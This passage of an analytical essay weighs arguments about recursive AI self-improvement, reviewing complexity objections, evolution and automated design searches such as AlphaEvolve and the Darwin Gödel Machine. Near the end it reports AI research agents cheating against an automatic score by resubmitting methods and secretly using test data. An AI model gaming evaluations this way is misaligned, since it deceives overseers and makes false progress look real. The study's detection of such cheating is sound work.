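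But the increase is very slow. Yampolskiy reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that in a series of self-improving programs, the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n. This is because the first program and the number n are enough to specify the nth program, and writing down n takes about log₂ n bits. After a million generations, the series can have gained only about 20 bits, which is less than three characters of text. Yampolskiy takes this to imply that self-improving programs could gain very little knowledge in practice.

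The theorem is correct, but it doesn't limit capability. In Mahoney's definitions, a goal assigns a score to each output of a program, and one program improves on another if, roughly, its score eventually passes the other's and stays higher. In an infinite series of programs, each can improve on the one before while the complexity hardly changes.

A more complex program is also not always more capable. A large file of random bits is extremely complex but can do nothing. A very short program could play perfect chess by working through every possible continuation, although it wouldn't finish its first move in the lifetime of the universe. A program that plays well on a real computer is longer and plays slightly less than perfectly. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure running time, so it leaves out most of what makes one chess program more useful than another. A commenter on the LessWrong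 post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity* adds that a universal program has a fixed complexity but can simulate programs of any complexity if it receives them as data. In the commenter's view, the argument amounts to the objection that a machine can build only machines it could already simulate. Even if that is true, the machine it builds can be much faster than the simulation.

The theorem also applies only to a system that gets nothing from outside. Mahoney's model of recursive self-improvement (*Is there a model for RSI?*, 2008) explicitly excludes agents that receive outside information about how to improve, and agents that change at random and are selected by a criterion they didn't choose. A real AI designer would have access to both outside information and outside selection, because it could read data, run experiments and measure the results. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates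 by an outside test can add up to about 10 bits, half of what a closed series gains in a million generations.

A sealed system runs out of improvements quickly in some cases. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is run on its own code, much like a compiler that compiles itself. It might become 20 per cent faster the first time and 3 per cent the second, and after a few more rounds it would have nothing left to improve.

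Yampolskiy also offers a short proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, but it modifies itself and then can. The original program was able to make that modification, so the modification is part of how the original program solves the problem. The program could therefore solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. In other words, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent is already as capable as that agent.

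In this proof, a system is "capable" of anything it could eventually bring about, including by building something else. By that definition, people in the Stone Age were already capable of landing on the Moon. The proof succeeds because nothing can become more capable in this sense, but it doesn't rule out anything people would ordinarily call improvement. It would be enough for the intelligence explosion argument if a designer took a year to build a successor that could solve in an hour problems the designer could never solve without it.

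### Classes of machines

The philosopher and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord bases a further objection on the way computer scientists classify machines by which problems they can solve, however long they take. A finite automaton has a fixed amount of memory, so it can tell whether a text contains an even number of brackets but not whether brackets nested to any depth all match. A Turing machine can do both. A hypercomputer, if one could exist, would also solve problems that no Turing machine can, such as determining whether any given program will ever stop. A Turing machine can't write a program that solves this problem, because another Turing machine could then run the program and solve it. So if a more intelligent system must belong to a higher class than its designer, no ordinary computer can design one.

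The mathematics is sound, but there is little reason to think that greater intelligence requires a higher class. Given enough memory, the home computer from 1980 is in the same class as the largest data centre. The weakest chess program and the strongest are in the same class too. The differences that matter in practice are speed, accuracy and the choice of what to compute.

Yampolskiy describes a similar view held by the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann, who arranges cognitive systems in an infinite hierarchy. Wiedermann puts the upper bound of human-level intelligence at a class called Σ₂, which includes problems that no Turing machine can solve in general, and doubts that machines will get any higher. But he expects future machines to solve the same problems as people "much faster and more reliably". A machine that did this across nearly all cognitive tasks would be superhuman in the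 strict sense, even if its class were no higher than ours.

The argument would be more troubling if human minds could do things that no Turing machine can, because computers might then never match them. *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of the side opposing Bringsjord in a planned debate book, replies that only a mathematical argument could show that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no such argument has won general acceptance. Chalmers adds that an AI doesn't have to be a classical computer. If brains rely on a physical process that no algorithm can reproduce, engineers could try to build machines that use the same process.

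*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) finds neither rational argument nor observation to support belief in the singularity, and concludes that its believers are fideists, people who believe on faith. This criticism concerns the evidence and doesn't show that a machine can't design a better one. The evidence that comes closest to answering it is biological.

### Evolution as a designer

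Evolution has no intelligence or foresight, but it produced people, so more intelligence can arise from less. Yampolskiy mentions a suggestion that a conservation law might make this impossible, as one does for perpetual motion machines, but evolution would already have broken such a law.

The example is consistent with the mathematics. Evolution isn't a closed system, because organisms live or die depending on how they fare in the world, and this puts information about the world into their genes.

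Chalmers argues from evolution that people can build human-level AI. He notes that one could resist the argument by claiming that evolution had supernatural help, relied on processes that no machine can reproduce, or needed an enormously complex history or an enormous amount of luck. He therefore restates the argument with the premise that evolution produced human intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which he finds plausible.

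Chalmers counts evolution as only an indirect example of starting from subhuman intelligence, because ancestors don't design their descendants. He adds that reaching AI this way would amount to artificial evolution. A person could set up such a process, so a subhuman AI would add little by running it unless it did so better than people could, for instance by proposing variations that were more likely to work.

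Artificial evolution might also require an infeasible amount of computation. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra's central estimate was that all the nervous systems in the history of life had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had similarly assumed that about 10²⁵ neurons were alive at any time over a billion years, and calculated that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate them all within a year. That is roughly 10³⁸ to 10⁵¹ operations in total, and most of the range reflects uncertainty about how closely one would have to simulate a neuron.

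The largest AI training runs of the mid-2020s used very roughly 10²⁷ operations, so Cotra's figure is about a hundred trillion times larger. But a designer wouldn't need to repeat all of this work. Bostrom points out that a human engineer could select directly for intelligence, which evolution did not do. Much of the computation in Cotra's total took place in the nervous systems of worms and insects, where it mostly served to keep them alive. On the other hand, the estimates cover only nervous systems. The physical world determined which animals survived, but anyone who repeated the process on a computer would have to simulate that world too.

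Carl Shulman and Bostrom raise a deeper problem in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Only intelligent beings can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so they always find themselves on a planet where it did, even if evolution succeeded on only one in 10³⁰ of the planets where simple life began. We therefore couldn't tell from our own existence whether evolution on Earth was lucky, which Chalmers mentions as a possible objection. If the odds were that low, Earth's history would understate the computation needed, because a designer that copied evolution might have to run the whole process 10³⁰ times to expect one success. That would take 10⁷¹ operations instead of 10⁴¹.

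How much this weakens the argument depends partly on how we should reason from our own existence. Some philosophers think a hypothesis gains support if it implies that there are more observers, but others reject this rule. If the rule is right, our existence favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because more planets would then have observers.

Shulman and Bostrom also look for evidence that the selection effect can't explain, such as the intelligence of crows and octopuses, which wasn't necessary for humans to exist. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system, so considerable intelligence seems to have evolved more than once. This suggests that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to something like a crow. We have no similar evidence about the remaining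 steps to human intelligence, because only one lineage produced a species that does science. The evolutionary evidence is therefore stronger for unintelligent design of subhuman intelligence than for unintelligent design of human intelligence.

### Generate-and-test

Evolution is an example of generate-and-test, a procedure that produces many candidates, tries them and keeps the ones that do better. The designer doesn't need to understand why a candidate works, which makes this the most promising method for a weak designer. Several AI systems already use it to search for better designs.

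If a fraction p of the candidates are real improvements, each trial uses c units of resources, and the evaluator never makes a mistake, then finding an improvement takes c/p units on average. A designer whose ideas are a hundred times less likely to work can therefore match a better one if its trials use a hundredth of the resources. When trials use few enough resources, a good evaluator matters more than good ideas.

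According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no search method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. This might seem to rule out a designer producing something more capable than itself. Chollet concludes from the theorem that general intelligence does not exist, and Yampolskiy concludes that searching through all possible minds is infeasible because nothing narrows the search.

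But most of the problems in that average have no pattern, while real problems usually do. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that a coin will land heads from the flips so far. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives a chance of about two in three. For a fair coin, the rule does only a little worse than always saying 50 per cent. For a biased coin, it does much better than that, whatever the bias. Similarly, a designer that varies a working design can do better than chance if good designs tend to resemble one another.

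Real evaluators make mistakes, which have a surprisingly large effect when good ideas are rare. Suppose a weak designer produces 100,000 ideas for improving an AI system, and one in 1,000 is a real improvement. A test passes 90 per cent of the real improvements and 1 per cent of the bad ideas. The ideas that pass go through a second test, and those that pass again go through a third. All three tests are equally accurate, and their errors are independent.

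| | Real improvements | Bad ideas | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| After one test | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| After two tests | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| After three tests | 73 | 0.1 | 99.9% |

Even at this accuracy, more than nine in ten of the ideas the test accepts are bad. If the designer adopted all of them, the system would get worse overall even if each bad idea did only about a tenth as much harm as a real improvement does good. After the second test, each bad idea would have to do about eight times as much harm as a real improvement does good for the system to get worse. Adding a second independent test can therefore turn a process that makes the system worse into one that improves it, without any change in the designer.

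The cost depends on what a trial involves. The first two tests take 101,089 trials and yield 81 real improvements, or about 1,250 trials for each. If a trial consists of timing a short program and costs a cent, each improvement costs about $12. If a trial is a training run that costs $1 million, each improvement costs about $1.25 billion. For a better designer, with one good idea in ten, 91 per cent of the ideas that passed a single test would be real improvements. Each would take about 11 trials, or about $11 million in training runs. The weaker designer's disadvantage therefore hardly matters when trials are cheap, but it would probably make the designer fail when they are expensive.

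Designers can reduce the cost by trying ideas on a small scale first. Suppose the first test is a small training run that costs $100, the second costs $10,000, and only the 91 ideas that pass both get the $1 million run. The total is about $112 million for 73 real improvements, or roughly $1.5 million each. This works only if results from small runs carry over to large ones. If an idea helps a small system but harms a large one, it will pass both cheap tests, and designers will discover the harm only in the $1 million run.

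Tests that share errors are a more serious problem. If the second test makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it removes nothing, and the share of real improvements stays at 8 per cent. Even a small overlap makes the second test much less useful. Suppose a tenth of the bad ideas that pass the first test exploit a flaw shared by all the tests, so that about 100 bad ideas pass every time. After two tests, only 43 per cent of the accepted ideas are real improvements, compared with 89 per cent when the tests are independent. A third test lowers the share to 42 per cent, because it rejects some real improvements but none of the bad ideas that exploit the shared flaw.

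An AI that judges its own designs, or has a copy of itself judge them, is likely to have this problem, because whatever misled it as a designer may also mislead it as a judge. Yampolskiy also worries that, because bugs that do no immediate harm are hard to detect, they may accumulate from one generation to the next, like mutations, until the system misjudges its successors or breaks down completely.

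The evaluator may also have to improve along with the designs. If good ideas become ten times rarer, as Thorstad's comparison with fishing suggests they might, only 45 per cent of the ideas that pass the same two independent tests will be real improvements. If they become a hundred times rarer, only 7 or 8 per cent will be. A loop could therefore stall even if the designer got no worse, because its tests would no longer be strict enough for the ideas that are left.

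Yampolskiy notes that nobody knows how to test for intelligence above one's own level. This matters less when success is easy to check. A poor chess player can see which of two programs wins, and a simple program can measure how well an AI predicts text it hasn't seen. A weak designer can rely on such tests even for systems much better than itself.

Testing whether a successor is better at designing AI is much harder. The most direct method is to let it design something and evaluate the results, but these depend heavily on luck when good ideas are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 of the current designer's ideas works, and its successor's success rate is 10 per cent higher. Even with a perfect evaluator, each would have to produce more than 800,000 ideas before the difference could be distinguished from chance (at two standard deviations). If the current designer had one good idea in ten, about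 7,500 each would be enough. A weak designer would therefore need a quicker test, such as a fixed set of design problems with known solutions, but its successors might learn to solve those problems without getting better at finding new improvements.

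## Automated searches that have improved AI systems

A designer whose ideas are mostly bad can still find good ones by generating many and testing each, if trials take little time and computation and the evaluator is reliable. AI researchers have used this method for years to design parts of AI systems, and some of the search programs had no general intelligence. In several cases, these programs found better designs than people had made for the same purpose.

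These searches differ in how much people decided beforehand. Every search has a set of candidates it can consider, called its space, and an evaluator that scores them. If people choose both, the search may find the best candidate in the space. But it can't find a better kind of candidate outside that space, or correct a score that leaves out something important. Choosing a good space is also part of designing an AI.

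The cases also differ in whether any gain made the next search better, as recursive self-improvement requires.

### Architectures and simple programs

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used a small neural network, called the controller, to design architectures (arrangements of layers and connections) for other neural networks. The system trained each design to recognise small pictures, measured its accuracy on new ones, and adjusted the controller to propose more designs like the accurate ones. It tested 12,800 designs, using up to 800 graphics processors at once. The best design misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 3.74 per cent for a similar human-designed network and 3.46 per cent for an improved version of that network.

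The controller could only describe networks, yet its designs came close to the best human work. But Zoph and Le had chosen the kinds of layer it could use and their possible sizes. Later researchers reduced the computation required about a thousandfold, mainly by letting candidate networks share trained weights. Then, in 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that a well-designed random search did about as well as leading methods on two standard benchmarks. Much of the networks' quality must therefore have come from the search spaces, which people had designed. Engineers still use architecture search, for instance to fit networks onto phones, but most large language models use variants of the transformer, which people designed in 2017.

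In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Esteban Real and colleagues, also at Google, tried to remove most of the human choices from the search. They started with empty programs and searched for short ones made of basic mathematical operations, such as multiplying a matrix by a vector. An evolutionary process changed programs at random and kept the ones that learned simple classification tasks best. It rediscovered two-layer neural networks and the standard way of training them, then added refinements that made the resulting program slightly better than a two-layer network designed by humans.

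Researchers had known about such networks for decades, so the search through the wider space mostly rediscovered old ideas. Some of the same researchers later started a search from a widely used training method instead of from nothing. In 2023, that search produced Lion, a simpler rule for adjusting a network's weights that did better on many tasks.

### A learning rule for game-playing agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring rewards. A learning rule determines how each experience changes the agent, and experts worked out the standard rules over decades. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues used a computer to search for a complete rule. The rule they found on toy problems also worked on Atari video games, although they claimed only "non-trivial performance" there. *Discovered Policy Optimisation*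 (2022) describes a search in a narrower space, in which human theory guarantees that every rule is sound. People then studied the winning rule and wrote a short formula that captured what they learned.

The clearest case of a machine out-designing experts came next, with a learning rule called DiscoRL. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe it in *disco rl*, a web page that accompanies their article in *Nature*. The rule is a neural network, or "meta-network", that takes an agent's predictions and rewards as input and determines how the agent should change. It starts with random settings, so at first agents trained with it learn nothing useful.

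The search runs hundreds of agents in parallel. Each plays its own game, but the same meta-network determines how they all learn. The system estimates how well the agents perform, calculates what small change to the meta-network would have made them perform better, makes that change, and repeats. The agents also make some predictions whose meaning nobody has specified, so the search can give them whatever meaning helps. Some of these predictions came to indicate upcoming large rewards, and others came to indicate how varied the agent's future choices would be.

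The search produced one rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games, and a second, Disco103, from those games and two further collections. Oh and colleagues tested both on three games that neither search had used, including the dungeon game *NetHack*. Across their benchmarks, the rules beat or were competitive with the best existing ones. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) also reports that Disco103 matched or surpassed human-designed rules on several benchmarks, but it raises the question of what happens when the agent has a teammate who is learning too. The rules of the games used for discovery don't change in response to what the agent learns.

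The process that found DiscoRL couldn't read a paper or explain what it had found, so general intelligence isn't necessary for beating experts at this task. But people supplied the games, the scores, the form of the meta-network and the method for improving it. *GREMLIN* (2026) reports an attempt to replace the human-made games with sixteen randomly generated environments. The resulting rule outperformed an untrained one on all 26 test games, but an untrained rule is a weak baseline, and it remains unclear whether the approach can produce a competitive rule.

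DiscoRL produces a better rule when it is given more games and computation, but the better rule doesn't improve the search. The rule trains agents that play games, while a human-designed method still trains the meta-network.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to propose changes to computer programs. These models contain far more knowledge than the controller in architecture search, but the system still depends on testing. The user provides a working program, which can be very crude, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes code that scores the results (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). AlphaEvolve then picks an earlier program from its database and prompts a language model to improve it, including other attempts and their scores in the prompt. It runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the database. In 2025,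 it used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced many ideas quickly, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which occasionally produced better ones.

A search that proposes better candidates needs fewer of them, so it can use more computing time to test each one. FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system, needed millions of proposals, each of which had to take no more than 20 minutes to test on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, so it can use around 100 hours of computing time on a single test, 300 times as much. It also gives candidates small tests first and discards the weak ones early.

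Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several gains in the company's own systems. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. It removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for a future AI chip, and engineers used formal checks to confirm that the circuit still worked. It sped up one version of FlashAttention, a widely used routine in language models, by up to 32.5 per cent. In mathematics, it improved on the best known solutions to about a fifth of more than 50 open problems. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969.

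Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, reports that Google now regularly uses the system in designing AI chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better policies for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models while improving the model's quality. These are company figures, and doubling the speed is easier if the code was poorly tuned before. Google's gains on routines that experts had already optimised are smaller but better evidence that the system can outdo good engineers.

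Other groups have obtained similar results. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system at Meta that writes kernels, the low-level routines that carry out an AI model's calculations. It made some kernels 1.5 to 2 times as fast on the company's real workloads and cut development time from weeks to hours. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. It can run on freely available language models, so at least some of these results don't require the most capable model.

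AlphaEvolve has sped up the training of Gemini, the language model it runs on. It found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in the training, which made that operation 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Novikov and colleagues also find that AlphaEvolve works better with better language models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones. Improvements to Gemini should therefore improve AlphaEvolve too.

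The 1 per cent saving is small. If 23 per cent faster means that the kernel takes 1/1.23 of its previous time, it must have accounted for about 5 per cent of training time, so even eliminating its running time entirely would save only that much. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of AI performance about threefold each year. At that rate, the field achieves a 1 per cent saving roughly every three days.

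Making training cheaper also doesn't necessarily make the model more intelligent. In the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a language model's prediction error is inversely proportional to about the 0.05 power of the computation used to train it. If Google used the saving for 1 per cent more training, the error would fall by about 0.05 per cent. Google DeepMind doesn't state in either announcement how much AlphaEvolve improved, but on this estimate the improvement would be too small to notice.

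### From proofs to tests

Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003 as a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements. It searches for proofs from axioms that describe its code, hardware, environment and goal. It makes a change only after proving that making it now will bring more expected reward than continuing to search. If the axioms are correct, every change it makes is therefore better in expectation than continuing to search. Such proofs are hard to find. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that runs tests for a coding program, which looks useful but may confuse a language model that was trained differently. A proof that the tool helps would require an exact account of how the model will respond and what tasks it will face. Nobody can supply that for a modern AI system, so the Gödel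 machine has stayed theoretical.

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. It starts with a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. The agent can rewrite its own code, including its tools, instructions and way of working. It can't change the underlying model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment.

In each round, the system chooses an agent from an archive of earlier ones, favouring those that score well and have few working descendants. Another language model, o1, reads the records of the agent's failures and suggests one improvement. The agent then writes that improvement into a copy of its own code. The system tests the copy on ten programming tasks to check that it still works. If it does, the system tests it on 50 more and adds it to the archive. The most promising agents are tested on another 140.

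Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems in Python software, while Polyglot has smaller exercises in several languages. They also ran versions with a part missing:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New agents that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | — |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
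| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% | — |

The Polyglot figures come from a sample of 50 tasks. On the whole benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

The third row allows an unusually direct estimate of how much the loop contributed. In that version, the starting agent makes every change, so improvements to the agents can't help with later changes. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so self-improvement accounts for about 11 points, a little over a third of the gain. On Polyglot it accounts for 10 of 24 points. The agents also became better at producing working descendants, which is close to what AI design ability means here.

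These estimates are rough, since a score of 50 per cent on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The full system also cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, compared with $10,000 for the versions without self-improvement or an archive, so the difference might have been smaller with equal budgets.

The archive was even more important. Without it, the system gained only three points on SWE-bench, because one bad change made every later change harder. The best agent descended from two versions that scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Chalmers considered this problem of the local maximum, and here a fairly simple search method was enough to get past it.

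Human engineers had built agents that did about as well. The best open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked scored 51 per cent on the same 200 tasks with the same model, and some closed systems did better. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine far surpassed Aider, a popular coding agent that people had developed for over a year. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements were sensible engineering changes, such as viewing only part of a file and trying again if a solution had changed only the tests.

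The fixed language model limits how much the search can improve the agent. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best SWE-bench agent, its score rose from 50 to 59.5 per cent without any further search. The same model scored only 19 per cent in the starting agent, so the discovered code also helped a model it had not been developed with. On Polyglot, however, the best agent, developed with o3-mini, raised the two Claude models' scores by only about one point each, which could be chance.

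Letting the system retrain its own model would remove this limit, but Zhang and colleagues left that for later work because training is expensive. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. A system that had to train a large language model for each of 80 candidates would need far more money or much better ideas.

### Improving the way improvements are made

The Darwin Gödel Machine gets better at improving itself only because its task and its self-modification are both programming. If its task were writing poetry, improving at that wouldn't make it better at editing its own code. It also can't change the step that decides what to improve.

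*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) removes both restrictions. Its system combines an agent that does a task and an agent that modifies agents in a single program. The program can change any part of itself, including how it makes improvements. On Polyglot, its gains were comparable to those of the earlier system, although it wasn't designed specifically for programming. It also made substantial progress at reviewing papers and designing rewards for training robots, where earlier self-improving systems struggled.

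The most relevant experiment tested whether the system had learned something general about making improvements. Zhang and colleagues took programs that had developed while working on paper review and robotics, and had them produce agents to grade solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They did this much better than the original program. Nearly all the benefit came from the part that modifies agents rather than the part that does tasks. The modifying part had acquired, among other things, a lasting memory and a way to track which changes had worked.

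This is good evidence that a subhuman AI can make itself a better designer of a certain kind of program. It supports the takeoff premise more directly than a higher coding score would. But the language models and tests stayed fixed and, in the main experiments, so did the method of choosing which program to modify. Zhang and colleagues say the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The similar scores on Polyglot also give no sign that making the improvement procedure editable speeds up progress in programming itself.

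### Who chooses the space

Both self-modifying systems write in Python, which can express any program a computer can run, so in principle their search space contains every possible AI design. But they consider only the designs their language models propose, and they keep only those that score well on tests people chose. *AutoML-Zero* had already shown that a larger search space is of little use without ideas about where to look in it.

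People still contribute when a second program chooses the search space, because that program is itself searching among possible spaces, and somebody has to decide which spaces it considers and how to score them. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about improvement procedures. Using a fixed program to improve the improver only moves the limit up a level, so they combine the levels in one program. It is therefore useful to compare searches by how much difficult work people still have to do.

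People still do much of this work when they use AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used the system for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months working out what to ask. They learned from early results which constraints they had failed to state and which scores led the search towards valid solutions. Users also have to choose a form of search, and the best one depends on the problem. Novikov and colleagues suspect that it is better to evolve a program that constructs the answer when solutions are symmetrical, and a program that searches for the answer when they are not. A user who chooses the wrong form may get nothing, even if AlphaEvolve works well.

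On the other hand, much of AI progress may not require new search spaces. Genewein and colleagues attribute the growing efficiency of AI algorithms mostly to many small changes, and less to breakthroughs like the transformer. A machine that could only improve components might then produce much of this progress, provided that people kept giving it components to improve.

If automated searches had made every part of Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, instead of one kernel, the gain would equal about ten weeks of progress at a threefold improvement each year. Automated searches would need to repeat that gain more than five times a year to match this pace by themselves. Each round would also start with components that the previous one had already optimised, and eventually the remaining gains would have to come from different components or a different kind of design.

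## AI research by language models with uneven abilities

An agent built on a language model can do much more of a researcher's job than a search program such as AlphaEvolve. It can read papers, propose an experiment, write the code, run it and write up the results. By late 2026, AI companies were using tens of thousands of these agents to help develop their next models, and several groups had compared the agents' work with that of human researchers.

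Agents beat experts by a wide margin in some comparisons, and in others write papers that experts reject outright. Much of the difference comes from whether the task can be scored automatically. It also matters who did the measuring, because many of the most striking figures come from the companies that sell the models.

### The profile of a 2026 model

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI credits its model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The same model puzzled the company by doing badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that players have to work out without instructions. Ordinary people can solve these games, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

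In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the same benchmark with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent came from the Standard harness, so only Astra's 62.7 per cent is comparable with it.

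With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at the lowest reasoning setting, far above its best score with the Standard harness. So most of its remaining weakness was in keeping track of what it had already worked out, and the adapter made up for that. A company that uses a model to design AI will presumably give it this software, so the higher score better indicates what the model can do as a designer. With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, still doesn't consider Astra an artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

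Another common measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* puts the horizon at about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, because it didn't have enough longer tasks, so the measure no longer distinguishes well between the best models. METR also measures it mainly on software tasks with a clear result, and a model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks can't simply replace someone for two days.

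These measures leave out most work for which nobody has defined success. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude still falls far short of people at choosing goals in both engineering and research.

### Tasks with an automatic score

Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

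Speeding up code is part of AI design, and Mythos Preview appears to be superhuman at this narrow task. Its 52-fold gain is 13 times the fourfold gain a person achieves in a working day, but that doesn't mean it is 13 times as good as a person. Measured in doublings, it got nearly three times as far, since a fourfold gain is two doublings and a 52-fold gain is between five and six. Anthropic doesn't give a figure for what a person could achieve in a month. The size of the gain also depends on how slow the code was to begin with. AlphaEvolve's 23 per cent gain on one of Gemini's kernels is a better guide to what to expect from code that a company already cares about.

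Also in April, Anthropic published a test on a less familiar problem, how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measures how much of the gap is closed between the weak model's own performance and what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

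If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents spent ten times as long on the problem, so the result doesn't show that one agent is a better researcher than one person. But a laboratory can buy 800 hours of agents' time much more easily than it can find 800 hours of researchers' time. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The solution also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, a common risk of testing ideas on a small scale.

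*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared agents with many more people. The study, mostly from Anthropic, covers ten alignment failures, or kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deception, flattery and claims that a source doesn't support. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, and tested each method by training a small model on one graphics processor for about half an hour. They could see one another's scores and build on the best methods.

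The score combined three to five tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction by which the method had narrowed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Chen and colleagues estimate that each agent costs $4 an hour, so five agents would cost about $130 for that time, not counting the graphics processors. A researcher received $1,200 for eight hours.

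Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. That was a serious handicap, because a method scored zero unless it improved the results on every test. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities. A researcher who learned that a single test had caused a zero might have been able to fix the problem quickly.

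The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scores, all of which include some luck. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. But luck isn't the whole explanation, because for all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

The agents did no better when they started from a human idea, so on these problems they apparently didn't need people to choose a direction. The range of ideas they tried narrowed slightly over time, but their scores kept rising, so the lack of variety one would expect among copies of a single model wasn't much of an obstacle here.

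In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5, which belongs to a cheaper line of models, train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored close to the released one on the ten failures. So a cheaper model can improve a more expensive one, at least in ways that people have already defined and learned to measure. But improving a model's behavior doesn't necessarily make it better at designing AI.

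Chen and colleagues found and excluded cheating by the agents in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, and others secretly used data from the tests. Anyone who relies on agents to improve AI against an automatic score has to keep checking for cheating, because undetected cheating will look like progress.

AI agents have also succeeded at automatically scored research tasks outside Anthropic. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list several examples, including agents run by the company Prime Intellect that beat its human baseline at training a small language model quickly.

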